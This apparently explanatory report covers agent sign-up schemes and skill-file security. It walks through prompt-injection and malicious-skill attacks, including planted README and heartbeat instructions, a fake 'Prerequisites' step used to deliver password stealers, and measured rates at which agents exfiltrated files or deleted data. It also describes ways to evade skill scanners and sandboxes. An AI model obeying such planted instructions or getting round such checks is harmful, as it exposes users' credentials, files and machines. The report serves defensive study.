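A correct code from Nia, like one from the first version of auth.md, proves only access to a mailbox. Scripts have been able to read email for decades, but people now give agents access to their mailboxes for everyday tasks such as sorting messages or booking travel, and login codes arrive in those same mailboxes.

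An agent may not need its user's mailbox. WorkOS describes agent platforms that create dedicated inboxes and check them for incoming codes. It also explains that authenticator apps generate codes from a stored secret and the current time, so an agent with the secret can calculate them. WorkOS concludes that two-factor authentication no longer guarantees that a human is present.

Instinct is a personal assistant that people contact by text message or phone. According to Fingerprint's *How to Detect Instinct's AI Agent*, it runs on a cloud computer with a real browser, the user's connected accounts and stored credentials. When a website asks for a login code, Instinct texts the user for it and enters it. If the user has connected the mailbox that receives the code, an agent with this design might not need to ask.

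When Instinct does ask a person for a code, they only answer a text and don't see the page that requested it. The website can't tell that an agent entered the code, because Instinct doesn't identify itself. Fingerprint sells bot-detection software and has an interest in making this sound alarming, but its own example of a detected Instinct visit gives the identification only "medium" confidence.

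The current auth.md claim would stop an agent with only a mailbox, at least where the service's login doesn't depend on email. It might not stop an agent like Instinct. The agent already has the link and the code, so if its browser is logged in to the service, it can open the page and type the code itself. A service that needs a person has to ask for something the agent can't operate, such as a hardware key that someone must touch.

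Many services don't need that much. If a service only needs a working address for bills and warnings, an emailed code is still enough, and the user may be glad that the agent handled it.

### Who has adopted the schemes

Adoption of auth.md looks small. A week after the launch, WorkOS listed NanoGPT, Webclaw, Headless Domains and Nate Davis as early adopters. On 26 August, Lumar rated adoption as "early pilots" and named Resend, here.now and Ora.ai as live services. Lumar found no independent count of how many services had published the necessary metadata. It left auth.md out of its scores, partly because one company controls the specification and was still renaming things that agents depend on.

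Support for ID-JAGs seems to be the slowest part to arrive. Agent Analytics' *Release notes* announce support for user-approved claims, but not for ID-JAGs or anonymous access. The AuthKit documentation offers registration by email or anonymously and lists no ID-JAG option. Lumar reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Cursor have been named as agent providers, but their agents may not yet be able to obtain ID-JAGs for these services. For now, services probably rely mostly on their own logins to verify users.

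Cloudflare helped WorkOS launch auth.md but doesn't yet accept registrations through it. On its auth.md page, Cloudflare tells agents not to attempt any of the three methods until it publishes the necessary metadata. It directs them instead to a Wrangler login, a scoped API token, an OAuth client or a temporary account. Only the temporary account lets an agent start without a person first logging in or setting up credentials.

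## The onboarding document as a source of commands

Each of these sign-up schemes needs an agent that will read an unfamiliar page and act on it. An agent that refused to take instructions from web pages couldn't join Moltbook or register through auth.md without help. But an attacker who gets to write the page can instruct the agent just as easily.

### How a document gets its authority

A language model works from one stretch of text, called its context. The software around the model starts the context with standing instructions, called the system prompt, then adds the user's requests and whatever the agent reads. Developers generally train models to give the system prompt the most weight.

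Agents save space by first loading only each skill's header, which contains its name and description. The header takes up about 100 tokens (word fragments), while the full instructions can run to about 500 lines, according to *Authoring Agent Skills* (Destefanis, 2026).

Li and colleagues point out that skill names and descriptions go into the system prompt at startup. A hostile sentence in a description therefore reaches the model even if the agent never uses the skill, so the header that contains it needs closer review than the instructions.

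Once the agent opens a skill, the framework treats its full text as an extension of the system prompt too. In principle, this gives the skill's author the same authority as the agent's operator, and a later request from the user isn't supposed to override the skill's instructions, although models differ in practice.

Destefanis adds that a model may defer or skip an instruction in a skill. A step that has to happen every time belongs in a hook, which is a command that the surrounding software runs at fixed points whatever the model decides. A skill's author can therefore strongly influence an agent but can't guarantee that it will follow the instructions. This matters less to an attacker, who can profit if only a fraction of agents comply, than to a service whose safety rule has to work in all of them.

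An onboarding document is an ordinary web page that gets its authority from the user, who tells the agent to read and follow it. The commands that Willison reproduced also saved Moltbook's early file into OpenClaw's skills folder, turning a page the agent had read once into an installed skill.

### One approval for everything the agent can do

Li and colleagues explain the consent gap by comparing the actions a skill declares with all the actions available to the agent. The user has the declared actions in mind when approving the skill, but the approval covers everything the agent can do. For example, a skill that handles PDF files might declare that it reads PDFs and saves the extracted text, but the agent may also be able to read the user's private keys, delete files and contact any server.

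In December 2025, researchers at Cato CTRL showed that a skill can do more than the user meant to approve. Their skill supposedly made GIF images, but its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning normal-looking output to the agent. The user had agreed to a GIF converter, and the same approval let the script encrypt the whole disk.

The skill format has an optional field, `allowed-tools`, where an author can list the tools a skill may use. But the standard doesn't require software to enforce the list. Anthropic's Claude Code applies it, while its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, ignores it. A user could test a skill in Claude Code, see the restriction work, and then run the skill without it in the Agent SDK.

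A rewritten skill keeps its approval because the approval isn't tied to a particular version of the text. A skill can also add lines to AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which many agents read at the start of every session. Those lines remain after the skill is uninstalled and can still affect the agent.

ChatGPT plugins, an earlier design that OpenAI offered from 2023 to 2024, were much stricter than skills. They could perform only the operations listed in a reviewed file, and their code ran on the plugin maker's servers. But they were harder to write, couldn't describe a long procedure, and had few users. Anyone who can write a page of instructions can write a skill, which helps explain why the format spread quickly despite its weaker protections.

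### Instructions that change after the agent has joined

Moltbook's skill file contained an entry for the agent to add to its list of regular tasks. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent was to download heartbeat.md from Moltbook and follow it. The agent also saved a copy of heartbeat.md when it joined, but the scheduled task used the live version, so an owner who inspected the saved copy learned only what the file had contained on the day the agent joined.

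On 5 February, Moltbook shortened the interval between downloads to 30 minutes, raising the maximum from six a day to 48. It also added a rules file, with limits for new agents, during the 40 days that Zerhoudi and colleagues covered. Owners didn't have to approve either change.

Moltbook presumably shortened the interval to make the site livelier, but the change seems to have left more posts without comments. The share of posts that received any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0%, because agents were producing new posts faster than they commented on them.

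Around 1 March, Moltbook replaced the eight-step checklist in heartbeat.md with a four-step routine and told agents not to post just because some time had passed. Daily posts dropped from 33,868 to 17,616. Zerhoudi and colleagues had only four days of data after the change, and posting had swung widely before, so the instruction may not account for the whole drop. The new file also asked agents to upvote every post or comment they enjoyed, but the share of comments with an upvote rose only from 4.4% to 4.8%.

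A hostile instruction would reach agents the same way. Someone who took over the domain could add a step to heartbeat.md that asked agents to upload their owners' private keys, and most running agents would read it within half an hour. It is harder to predict how many would comply, since a model may recognise the request as theft. An attacker could start with a more routine-looking step, such as a new "backup".

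Willison hoped in January that Moltbook's owner would never act against its users or lose control of the site. When Meta bought the site in March, it gained the ability to instruct every agent that still checked heartbeat.md.

If a skill depends on an outside page, an attacker can change the agent's instructions without scheduled downloads. The Hacker News (2026) describes an experiment by the security firm AIR, which published a skill for building landing pages with Google's design tool Stitch. The skill had no setup instructions and sent agents to a documentation site that AIR controlled. At first, the link led to the real Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions to download and run a script, which sent the user's email address to AIR.

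AIR, which was also launching a marketplace for managed skills, says it reached about 26,000 agents, but nobody else has confirmed the number. The method is convincing even without that number, because the skill's own files never changed, so checking them again would have revealed nothing.

Many legitimate skills have the same weakness. Li and colleagues cite a survey by AIR's researchers of 142,836 published skills, in which 17,822, or about one in eight, relied on outside instructions with no good reason to trust that they would stay the same. Most of those links presumably lead to ordinary documentation, but somebody could still rewrite any of those pages after a user has approved the skill.

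### Hints in a tool's output

Agents also take instructions from the programs they run, which is why the `--temporary` hint in Cloudflare's Wrangler works even though the user hasn't mentioned temporary accounts and there is no skill file.

This helps when the message comes from Cloudflare. But a compromised version of the tool could print a different command in the same place, and the model would receive it as the same kind of text.

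Agents don't accept every such hint, though. Bagmar and Saraf (2026), in *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, built a project that printed an error message recommending that an unrelated package be installed. They tried it on nine combinations of a model and a harness, the software that runs the model's commands. All nine refused the package in all ten runs. The agents noticed that the project's files didn't list the package and the project already contained the code that was supposedly missing.

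That result is reassuring, but Wrangler's hint would probably pass both checks. It comes from the tool the agent is already using, suggests one of that tool's own options, and solves a real problem. Bagmar and Saraf didn't test a malicious hint with these qualities, which would be harder to reject than the one in their experiment.

Tool output can also include warnings, and models differ in how often they pass them on to the user. In another test, Bagmar and Saraf asked two models to install packages that had known security flaws. The installer, npm, reports such flaws after installation. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the warning on in all 20 cases, while GPT-5.5 did so once.

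### Tests with hostile setup guides

A README introduces a software project and usually explains how to install it. When a user asks an agent to set up the project, the README works much like an onboarding document because it contains the steps.

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) took 500 real README files and added a setup instruction to send a private file to someone else. They gave the files to a computer-use agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and counted an attack as successful only if the private data left the machine. The success rate reached 85%. Plain commands worked better than polite suggestions, which the agent sometimes treated as optional and skipped.

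An instruction to email the file worked in only one or two of seven trials. An instruction to copy it to a remote server with a shell command worked in at least six of seven, provided the text was in the README or no more than two links away. The outcome for the victim is the same, so the agent seems to have reacted more to the familiar look of a risky email than to the loss of the data.

Moving the instruction to a linked page didn't protect the agent. Most types of attack succeeded at least as often with one link as with none, and success rates generally fell only after two links. Kao and colleagues suggest letting agents follow at most one level of links, but by their own figures, that limit would still allow some of the most successful attacks. With only seven trials per combination, the exact pattern is uncertain.

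In another test, the agent OpenDevin found the private file, wrote the correct command to copy it out and ran it. The attack failed because OpenDevin was running in a container that blocked outgoing connections.

Fifteen people, most with technical backgrounds, each reviewed three of the altered files, and none identified the planted instruction. Their task was to improve the clarity of the text, so this isn't a fair test of a security review, but it may be fairly close to how people skim an installation guide before handing it to an agent.

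Sonnet 3.7 is an old model by now. Bagmar and Saraf tested newer ones in July 2026, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with projects whose setup files led to the wrong software. The user's request was simply to set up the project and install everything it needed. These are the combined results for the nine combinations:

| Hostile content | Caught before installation |
|---|---|
| Obvious misspelling of a package name | 268 of 270 runs |
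| Untrusted package server at an outside web address | 30 of 90 runs |
| Untrusted package server hidden in the list of requirements | 25 of 90 runs |
| Package version with a published security flaw | 0 of 270 runs |
| Installation hint in an error message | 90 of 90 runs |

The agents were good at spotting wrong names but poor at questioning where a package came from. Companies often run their own package servers, so an extra server address looks normal in a setup guide. Onboarding documents pose the same problem, because a registration address on an unfamiliar domain may well belong to a legitimate company that handles sign-ups for the service.

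The harness mattered as much as the model. Opus 4.8 caught an untrusted server on the same machine in all ten runs in Claude Code, but in only nine of 30 in GitHub's Copilot CLI. When the server was at an outside address, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caught it every time in Copilot CLI and never in Claude Code. A service that publishes an onboarding document usually can't know which model and harness will read it.

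Specific warnings help, but someone has to foresee each kind of attack and write a warning for it. When Bagmar and Saraf told the three OpenAI models in their test to check package sources, detection of the hidden server rose from zero to as much as 93%. The same warning did not improve detection of package versions with known flaws. Sonnet 4.6 needed a separate instruction to check versions, and then refused in all ten runs.

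*Beyond the Payload*, published in August 2026, found lower success rates for attacks hidden in a configuration file. When agents were asked to prepare a project's environment, the attack succeeded in 31.0% of runs for Codex with GPT-5.4, 25.0% for Codex with GPT-5.5 and 5.6% for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. A vague, badly typed version of the request raised these figures to 37.5%, 32.5% and 14.3%. The attacks differ too much from those of Kao and colleagues for a comparison to measure progress. Some current agents do seem considerably harder to fool, but even a 5.6% success rate is high for a file that thousands of agents will read.

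*Trojan's Whisper* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a subtler attack that doesn't give the agent a harmful command. OpenClaw lets a skill add guidance files to the agent's context at startup. One malicious skill's guidance described the folders that hold a project's version history as temporary files that are safe to remove. When the user later asked the agent to free up disk space, it deleted those folders.

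Liu and colleagues wrote 26 such skills and installed them on a simulated developer's computer containing fake keys, projects and notes. They tested each skill with two ordinary requests on six models, for 312 runs in total. The attack success rate ranged from 16.0% to 64.2% across the models, and DeepSeek-V3.2 was the most vulnerable.

Those percentages cover very different kinds of harm. Ten of the skills were designed to make the agent take a dangerous action, eight to make it give unsafe advice, and eight only to add advertising or similar content to its answers. The paper's figures are also inconsistent, since its introduction mentions 78 requests and a success rate of up to 89%. The paper is better evidence that the method works than of how often it works.

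### What it costs to keep instructions fixed

One defence is to pin a skill, which means keeping a particular version until someone decides to change it. The software can enforce this with a content hash, a short value calculated from the file. Editing even one character of the file changes the hash. Li and colleagues propose tying the user's approval to that hash, so an edited skill needs new approval before the agent can use it.

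Requiring owners to approve every change would be a nuisance for a service like Moltbook. Zerhoudi and colleagues identified six changes to its instruction files in about a month, so each owner would have had six approvals to deal with. Owners who ignored the requests would have kept agents running on old instructions, and Moltbook would have had to support several versions at once. Li and colleagues suggest asking again only when a change is large enough, but an attacker may only need to replace one web address, which is a tiny edit.

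A user who pins a skill also misses improvements and any security fixes until the next approval. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) compared earlier and revised versions of skills in a sandbox. Agents using the revised versions took the required action more often, and judges who didn't know which version an agent had used rated the final results as modestly more correct.

A hash protects only the files it covers. In AIR's experiment, the skill's hash would have stayed the same throughout. An agent signing up for a service also has no earlier version of the file to compare with. An attacker who can replace the file on the service's site can also replace a hash published there, so the hash would have to come from somewhere else, such as an independent registry or the agent provider.

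Harmless edits also cause trouble, because correcting a typo changes a file's hash just as an attack would. *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes separate fingerprints for the parts of a skill that remain similar when someone rewords it. A reviewer could then find the closest approved version and check only the differences. This would save work, but a close match doesn't show that the remaining differences are safe, and part of the method is still a prototype.

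Digital signatures suit frequent updates better. The service signs each version with a private key, and the agent checks the signature with a public key obtained separately. Moltbook could then change heartbeat.md without asking owners each time. Someone who took over the website but not the private key couldn't issue instructions that agents would accept. The service has to keep that key secure and off the web server, and have a way to replace it if it leaks.

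A signature doesn't help if the service turns hostile or sells the key along with the business. A public log of every signed version would at least let outsiders see what had changed and when. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) still listed such a log as future work in March, along with signing through existing login accounts. Li and colleagues mention a curated registry that already signs skills, but authors and agents don't have to use it.

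In *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, Metere (2026) raises a more basic objection, that a signature shows who endorsed a skill but not how it behaves. His proposed system therefore gives each skill a verification level. With an unverified skill, every action the agent can't undo needs a person's approval. If a trusted signer has examined the skill and vouched for a list of actions it may take, those actions can go ahead without that approval. A further level requires the skill to pass adversarial tests. This gives the service a reason to have its instructions checked, but each new version has to qualify for its level again.

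Metere would also freeze every skill for the length of a session. If the agent tried to edit one, the system would record the attempt and ask for approval, and the edited skill would need to pass verification before the next session. This would stop a skill from changing while the agent relies on it, but it would also delay urgent corrections. OpenClaw runs continuously, so somebody would have to decide when a session ends. With a daily restart, a correction that now reaches Moltbook's agents in half an hour could take a day.

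Freezing the skill file achieves little if it still contains an order to download another page and obey it. Moltbook would have to freeze the heartbeat instructions too, or agents would have to treat the downloaded page as information and not follow commands in it.

A service can make all of this easier by keeping facts that change often out of its instructions. Moltbook, for example, can enforce a posting limit on its servers and report the current number through its API, without editing a document that agents follow. auth.md already does this in part by putting registration addresses in structured data and giving that data priority over the prose. An attacker who controlled the site could still supply a false address, but software can check an address against a list of expected domains far more easily than it can judge a paragraph of instructions.

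## Malicious skill files: how common they are and how well they are caught

A service has some reason to keep its own onboarding document honest, but most skills come from strangers through registries, which are public sites where agents or their users download skill files. One of the largest is ClawHub, the registry for OpenClaw. Estimates of the share of listed skills that are dangerous range from one in four to about one in a thousand, mainly because researchers have counted different things.

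A vulnerable skill contains a weakness that could harm its user, whether or not the author intended it. A flagged skill has triggered a scanner warning, rightly or wrongly. A malicious skill is one whose author intended harm, and so far a person has usually had to establish that intent.

### One in four or one in a thousand

*Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest figure. In December 2025, the researchers collected skills from two registries, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and ran 31,132 of them through a scanner that combined fixed rules with a language model. The scanner reported at least one vulnerability in 26.1% of them. The definition of a vulnerability covered deliberate password theft, careless code, and practices that could lead to harm, such as requesting more file access than the task needs. The researchers acknowledge that the scanner couldn't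 reliably tell these apart. Skills for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, partly because legitimate tools for breaking into systems look like attacks.

The 26.1% is the share of skills flagged as vulnerable. The paper also rates 5.2% of skills, about 1,600, as high-severity and describes their patterns as strongly suggesting malicious intent. A follow-up by some of the same researchers confirmed far fewer malicious skills.

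*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 98,380 skills collected from the same two registries in January. Pattern matching and a language model flagged 4,287 of them. The researchers ran each flagged skill in an isolated container stocked with fake passwords and keys, and 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented server. Two reviewers confirmed 157 of these as malicious, or 0.16% of the original collection.

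That figure probably leaves out some malicious skills, because each run was limited to 60 seconds. When the researchers rechecked a tenth of the unconfirmed candidates, 1.9% were attacks they had missed. At that rate, the full set of unconfirmed candidates would contain about 80 more malicious skills. Another 93.2% of the rechecked skills contained triggers that hadn't fired, and it is unclear how many would have done harm. The researchers did not run the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern.

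It may also be too high. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs*, reviewed the 157 again and judged only 95 to be malicious, 34 harmless and 28 risky or unclear. Liu, Chen and colleagues point out that the registries removed all 157 once notified, but a registry has little to gain from keeping a stranger's skill after a security researcher reports it.

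A third figure comes from the ToxicSkills research by the security company Snyk. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk found critical security flaws in 13.4% of public skills on ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports that Snyk confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills, or 1.9%. So most of the 13.4% again reflects flaws and warnings rather than confirmed malicious payloads. Even 1.9% is about 12 times the rate that Liu, Chen and colleagues found elsewhere, probably because attackers were uploading large numbers of malicious skills to ClawHub at the time.

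A larger search in March gave a result closer to January's. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries and flagged 620, and manual review confirmed 400 of them as malicious. That is 0.27% of the total, but the true share may be higher because nobody reviewed the skills the scanner passed.

| Source | Skills | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132, December 2025 | Flagged as vulnerable | 26.1% |
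| Snyk | ClawHub | Flagged for critical flaws | 13.4% |
| Snyk | 3,984 on ClawHub | Confirmed malicious | 1.9% |
| *MalSkills* | 150,108 in seven registries, March 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 0.27% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380, January 2026 | Confirmed malicious | 0.16% |
| Yang, Ying and colleagues | The same 98,380 | Still malicious after a second review | 0.10% |

Accidental flaws also look rarer once someone checks them by hand. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, examined all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March. Among the skills whose outside software they could identify, 49.6% used a version with a publicly known flaw, but an agent's input could reach the flawed code in only 3.0% of the affected skills. Manual review confirmed that 315 skills, about 0.6% of the registry, had a hole in their own code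 that an attacker could use to run commands.

Those 315 matter because an attacker can exploit them without writing the skill. A command planted in a web page can reach the flaw when the agent passes the page's text to the skill. The researchers tested this with a live agent and 200 flagged skills, and the planted command ran in 48.5% of them. Almost every time, the agent had put the text into its own command line, which executed the command before the skill started. The command reached a flaw in the skill in only 5.0% of the 200, so repairing every skill on ClawHub would have prevented few of these attacks.

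### ClawHavoc, from upload to theft

In February 2026, researchers reported 1,184 malicious packages on ClawHub, roughly a fifth of the skills then listed. *SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) links them to ClawHavoc, a campaign that spread password-stealing software through fake productivity skills. Accounts differ on whether all 1,184 were part of that campaign.

Guo and colleagues collected 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and its mirrors, many of them probably from this campaign. Two accounts published 81% of the sample. Most of the skills (86.3%) disguised the malware as other software that had to be installed first.

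One malicious skill was named google-workspace. Its skill file had an ordinary-looking "Prerequisites" section that listed a program named openclaw-agent as required and linked to a password-protected archive. An agent that accepted this as normal setup would download the archive, open it with the supplied password and run the program inside. In the ClawHavoc attacks, software installed this way collected the victim's saved credentials and sent them to the attacker.

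The skill contained only text and a link, so a scanner checking its files for malicious code would have found none. The archive's password also keeps many automatic scanners from inspecting its contents.

The campaign needed little original work, since only 193 of the 703 skills were left after Yang, Ying and colleagues removed duplicates. Liu, Chen and colleagues had found similar mass production in January, when a single publisher accounted for 85 of the 157 malicious skills they identified. Each impersonated a different brand, but all 85 contained the same 26 lines assuring users that their credentials were never transmitted. They also instructed the agent to download and run a program from the attacker's server.

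Registries made this easy because anyone could publish. At the time of the January study, skills.rest and skillsmp.com filled their listings by crawling public code repositories and didn't vet what they found. Guo and colleagues cite a rise in submissions on the major platforms from under 50 a day to more than 500 within weeks, which would have been hard for a small team to review by hand.

*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) found that 77.86% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June had no stars and no comments from users. Download counts can't replace this feedback, because they show only that people fetched a skill, not that anyone read it.

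When agents find and install their own skills, one more check is lost, because no person browses the registry who might notice a day-old account or wonder why a calendar tool needs a separate program. The agent can search by description, which the attacker wrote, and install the closest match with one command. If it also approves its own commands, nobody sees the false prerequisite before the program runs.

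### How often agents follow a malicious skill

Earlier tests with hostile setup guides showed that results depend heavily on the model and on how the attacker words the instruction. Skill-Inject, a benchmark by Schmotz and colleagues, ran similar tests with skill files. According to Yang, Fu and colleagues, it found that coding agents were broadly susceptible.

Their own risk assessment, from August 2026, is much larger. They took 471 real attack commands for Linux from a library that security teams use for testing, and had six language models each write a harmless-sounding description for every command. Each of the resulting 2,826 skill files presented its command as a mandatory check to run before any other work. The agents had to build a simple web app in a folder containing one of these files, with every action approved automatically.

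Gemini CLI, running Gemini 3 Flash, accepted the malicious step in 95.5–96.1% of runs. Qwen Code, running Qwen3-Coder-Plus, did so in 71.6–74.0%. Neither is a leading model now. Acceptance rates varied little with the model that wrote the description, so an attacker could use a small free one. The agents explicitly flagged the command as unsafe in only 1.99% of all runs. Qwen Code sometimes rejected the step as irrelevant to building a web app rather than as unsafe.

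These percentages count agents that stated an intention to run the command. The researchers confirmed that a command was executed in only one of 5,629 runs. They attribute this to the 120-second limit and the restrictions of the test environment, which is plausible but leaves the true rate unknown. Qwen's transcripts were also hard to classify. The three models that judged them gave estimates ranging from 22.4% to 94.8%, although a human check of a sample supported a figure near 71%.

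Telling the agents to review the available skills and carry out the necessary steps without asking may also have pushed the results up, though people set up agents to work unattended in roughly the same way.

In *PhantomSkill*, Lin and Yu (2026) counted an attack as successful only if the harm occurred. Their method leaves the skill file unchanged and disguises the attack as a careless programming mistake in an accompanying script. The script does its advertised job until it meets a condition that the attacker controls.

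With GPT-5.5 in the coding tool Cursor, the disguised attack worked in 58.8% of trials, and the agent warned the user or hesitated in 11.4%. An openly malicious script worked in 46.3% and drew warnings in 25.4%. Malicious instructions written directly into the skill file never worked on GPT-5.5. This differs from the Gemini result, but the two studies used different attacks and defined success differently.

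The choice of model affected the attack's success more than the disguise did. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 90.0% of the disguised scripts, and the attack succeeded in 3.3% of trials. With GLM-4.7-Flash, the attack succeeded in 95.6% of trials with the disguise and 92.2% without it. A registry can't control which model will open a skill, so it can't rely on the agent to catch what its scanners miss.

### What the scanners catch

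In November, Yang, Ying and colleagues published a comparison of six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. Four of the six were already in use at registries. The other two, including skill-vetter, came from the community. Some of the results were:

| Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills blocked | Model cost per skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own rules | 7.4% | 0% | None |
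| Cisco skill-scanner, rules only | 36.1% | 12.0% | None |
| Nvidia skillspector, rules only | 52.0% | 17.3% | None |
| Cisco skill-scanner with Qwen3.6 | 95.1% | 17.8% | $0.0004 |
| Nvidia skillspector with GPT-5.4 | 94.2% | 22.2% | $0.16 |
| Tencent AI-Infra-Guard with GPT-5.4 | 86.1% | 8.5% | $0.55 |
| skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 | 93.0% | 6.3% | $0.001 |
| skill-vetter with GPT-5.4 | 94.6% | 30.8% | $0.51 |

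Adding a language model to a scanner helps it catch malicious skills, especially when the attack is in prose. On one set of malicious skills written mostly in plain language, Cisco's scanner caught 7.5% with its rules alone and 96.8% with Qwen3.6 added. More expensive models didn't reliably give better results. With the expensive model, skill-vetter blocked nearly five times as many harmless skills as with the cheap one.

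Across a whole registry, even the best of these scanners would raise far more false alarms than real ones. If 0.27% of ClawHub's 65,175 listings in June were malicious, the rate from *MalSkills*, that would be about 175 skills. At the rates in the table, skill-vetter with Qwen3.6 would catch about 160 of them but also block around 4,100 harmless skills, or about 25 false alarms for every malicious skill caught. Scanning everything would cost roughly $76. Paying people to review the alerts would cost more, and skipping that review would drive away thousands of honest authors.

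The causes of the false alarms are a particular problem for services that want agents to register themselves. Yang, Ying and colleagues traced the mistaken findings and found that the largest group, 36%, involved access to credentials or other local data. In one case a scanner blocked a phone-call skill for sending its API key to the service that had issued it, which is the normal use of an API key. An honest onboarding document such as Moltbook's contains instructions to do much the same, so a scanner can mistake it for credential theft too. The main difference is where the key goes, and a scanner can judge that only if it can identify which domains belong to the service.

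Across the three models tested, skill-vetter missed 177 malicious samples. In 151 of those cases, the model identified the suspicious behaviour but then dismissed it. Clearer prompts improved skill-vetter's combined score for catches and false alarms in eight of nine settings, so some of this is fixable.

### Running the skill first

Running a skill in a sandbox can help settle what its text leaves unclear. In *The Devil Wears Markdown*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) had an agent try each skill in a sandbox that blocked dangerous actions but recorded the attempts. A language model then assessed those records together with the skill's text and the results of pattern matching.

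The system caught 68 of 80 malicious skills and wrongly flagged five of 60 harmless ones. Cisco's scanner with a small language model caught the same share of malicious skills but flagged 40 of the harmless ones. Most of the improvement within the new system came from the sandbox records. But 60 harmless skills is a small sample, and the system's 8% false alarm rate is still higher than skill-vetter's in the larger test.

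Cisco's scanner also shows why a single accuracy figure is of little use. Without a language model, it flagged 55% of harmless skills in this test and 12% in the one by Yang, Ying and colleagues. The two tests used different samples and perhaps different rules for turning several alerts into a verdict. Any claim that a scanner catches 90% of attacks should also give its false-alarm rate.

SkillGate is designed for very few false alarms and low cost. It sits between the agent and skill sources, and checks each skill before the agent loads it. It first compares the text with 530 known patterns. If none match, as with 67.2% of the test files, it lets the skill through. Otherwise it sends short extracts around the matches to GPT-5.4-mini, and blocks, quarantines or allows the skill depending on the answer.

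In a test with 150 malicious and 1,500 harmless skills, SkillGate caught 76.9% of the malicious ones and wrongly flagged 1.13% of the harmless ones. The check took 0.8 seconds on average and used 77% fewer tokens than sending the model every file in full. At these rates, SkillGate would catch about 135 malicious skills in the ClawHub example above and miss about 40. It would also raise about 735 false alarms, which would make the review queue much more manageable.

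SkillGate reads the skill's text and doesn't watch what the agent does afterwards, although its developers call it a runtime defence. It might catch the false prerequisite in google-workspace, but it couldn't catch a linked web page that became malicious a week after the agent loaded the skill, unless that page also passed through SkillGate.

### How attackers get around the checks

SkillGate's results apply to attackers who don't know it is in use. Its patterns are public, so an attacker can keep rewording a skill until none match. With the default settings, SkillGate then never sends the skill to the language model. Even without such rewording, 15 of the 150 malicious test skills matched no pattern.

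PhantomSkill disguises malicious scripts as careless code, which people tend to treat less urgently than malware. Cisco's scanner with GPT-4o labelled every openly malicious script as malware, but only 76.3% of the disguised ones, although it reported 98.9% of the disguised ones as vulnerable. A registry that blocks malware but only lists vulnerabilities would have let about a quarter of the disguised scripts through. Snyk's scanner labelled 98.9% of the disguised scripts as malware, but Lin and Yu give no false-alarm rate for it.

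Blocking every vulnerable skill would close this gap, but it could also remove a quarter of all skills, depending on how one counts. Most of those were written by people who meant no harm.

An attacker can also write a script that does nothing for its first few minutes, which would have outlasted the 60-second runs in the January study, or one that does nothing harmful when it finds signs of a sandbox. Truong-Le and colleagues accept that a clean run doesn't show that a skill is safe.

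Developers may be tempted to tune scanners to the last campaign. Guo and colleagues generated 3,214 additional malicious skills that covered a much wider range of attacks than the real ones, and confirmed in a sandbox that they worked. The strongest scanner made for skills caught 98.4% of attacks carried in code but did far worse on those carried in instructions. VirusTotal, a service that combines many antivirus engines, ranked near the bottom on the full set but at the top on the real samples alone. Those samples came mostly from one campaign, so a high score on them is weak evidence that a scanner will catch the next one.

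### What registries have changed

By March, ClawHub was using its own moderation rules and VirusTotal, and skills.sh was using scanners from three security companies. *MalSkills* still found 262 previously unreported malicious skills across both and a third registry that also advertised security checks.

ClawHub has since added scanners that use language models. In June, according to Xiong and Zhang, at least one of its three scanners flagged 24,148 of the 61,990 skills they had all checked, but all three flagged only 446. The scanner based on a language model had labeled 22,862 skills "suspicious" and only one "malicious", so whoever reads the label has to decide whether a "suspicious" skill is safe.

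Two reviewers examined 180 skills without seeing the scanners' verdicts and judged whether each raised a definite concern that a person should look into. A skill did not have to be malicious to count. The language-model scanner had flagged about 61% of the skills that raised such a concern, and the other two scanners had flagged 22% and 25%. Among skills that no scanner had flagged, an estimated 24% also raised one. The reviewers drew their sample from only 276 skills whose files they could match exactly, so these rates may not hold for the whole registry.

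By November, ClawHub was running the Nvidia and Tencent scanners alongside its own rules. Nvidia's scanner recommended against installing 45.8% of the skills for which Yang, Ying and colleagues collected results. Following that advice would rule out so many skills that many people will presumably learn to ignore it. An agent that installs skills from the command line may never see the warning.

Some registries have changed less. Yang, Ying and colleagues list no scanner for skills.rest or skillsmp.com, the two sites in the January study. Skillsmp.com now indexes more than four million skill files.

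ClawHub has also become harder for outsiders to check. Between March and June, the public repository of its published skill files went offline, and the site stopped showing the text of users' comments. Li, Guo and colleagues had used a public copy of that kind to examine every skill on ClawHub, and repeating their study would now take much more work.

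## How a token is stolen or misused after the agent receives it

Even an agent that has never installed a malicious skill has to store its token and use it, perhaps for months. An attacker can copy the token and use it from another computer, or trick the agent into using it to make requests for the attacker. Careful storage and short token lifetimes protect much better against copying than against trickery.

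### Where the copies are

Suppose an agent registers with an email-sending service and receives an API key. Within a day, copies of the key could be in all of these places:

| Place | How the key gets there | Who else may be able to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Model context | The service's reply contains it, or a script prints it | The company running the model, and anyone who can get the agent to repeat it |
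| Conversation history | The agent platform saves the session | Anyone with access to the user's account or a shared transcript |
| Local file | The agent saves it for later sessions | Most software running under the same login |
| Environment variable | A startup script loads it | Programs that the agent starts |
| Command line and shell history | The agent puts it in a command | Other programs on the machine |
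| Log | A tool records the full request | Anyone who can read the logs |
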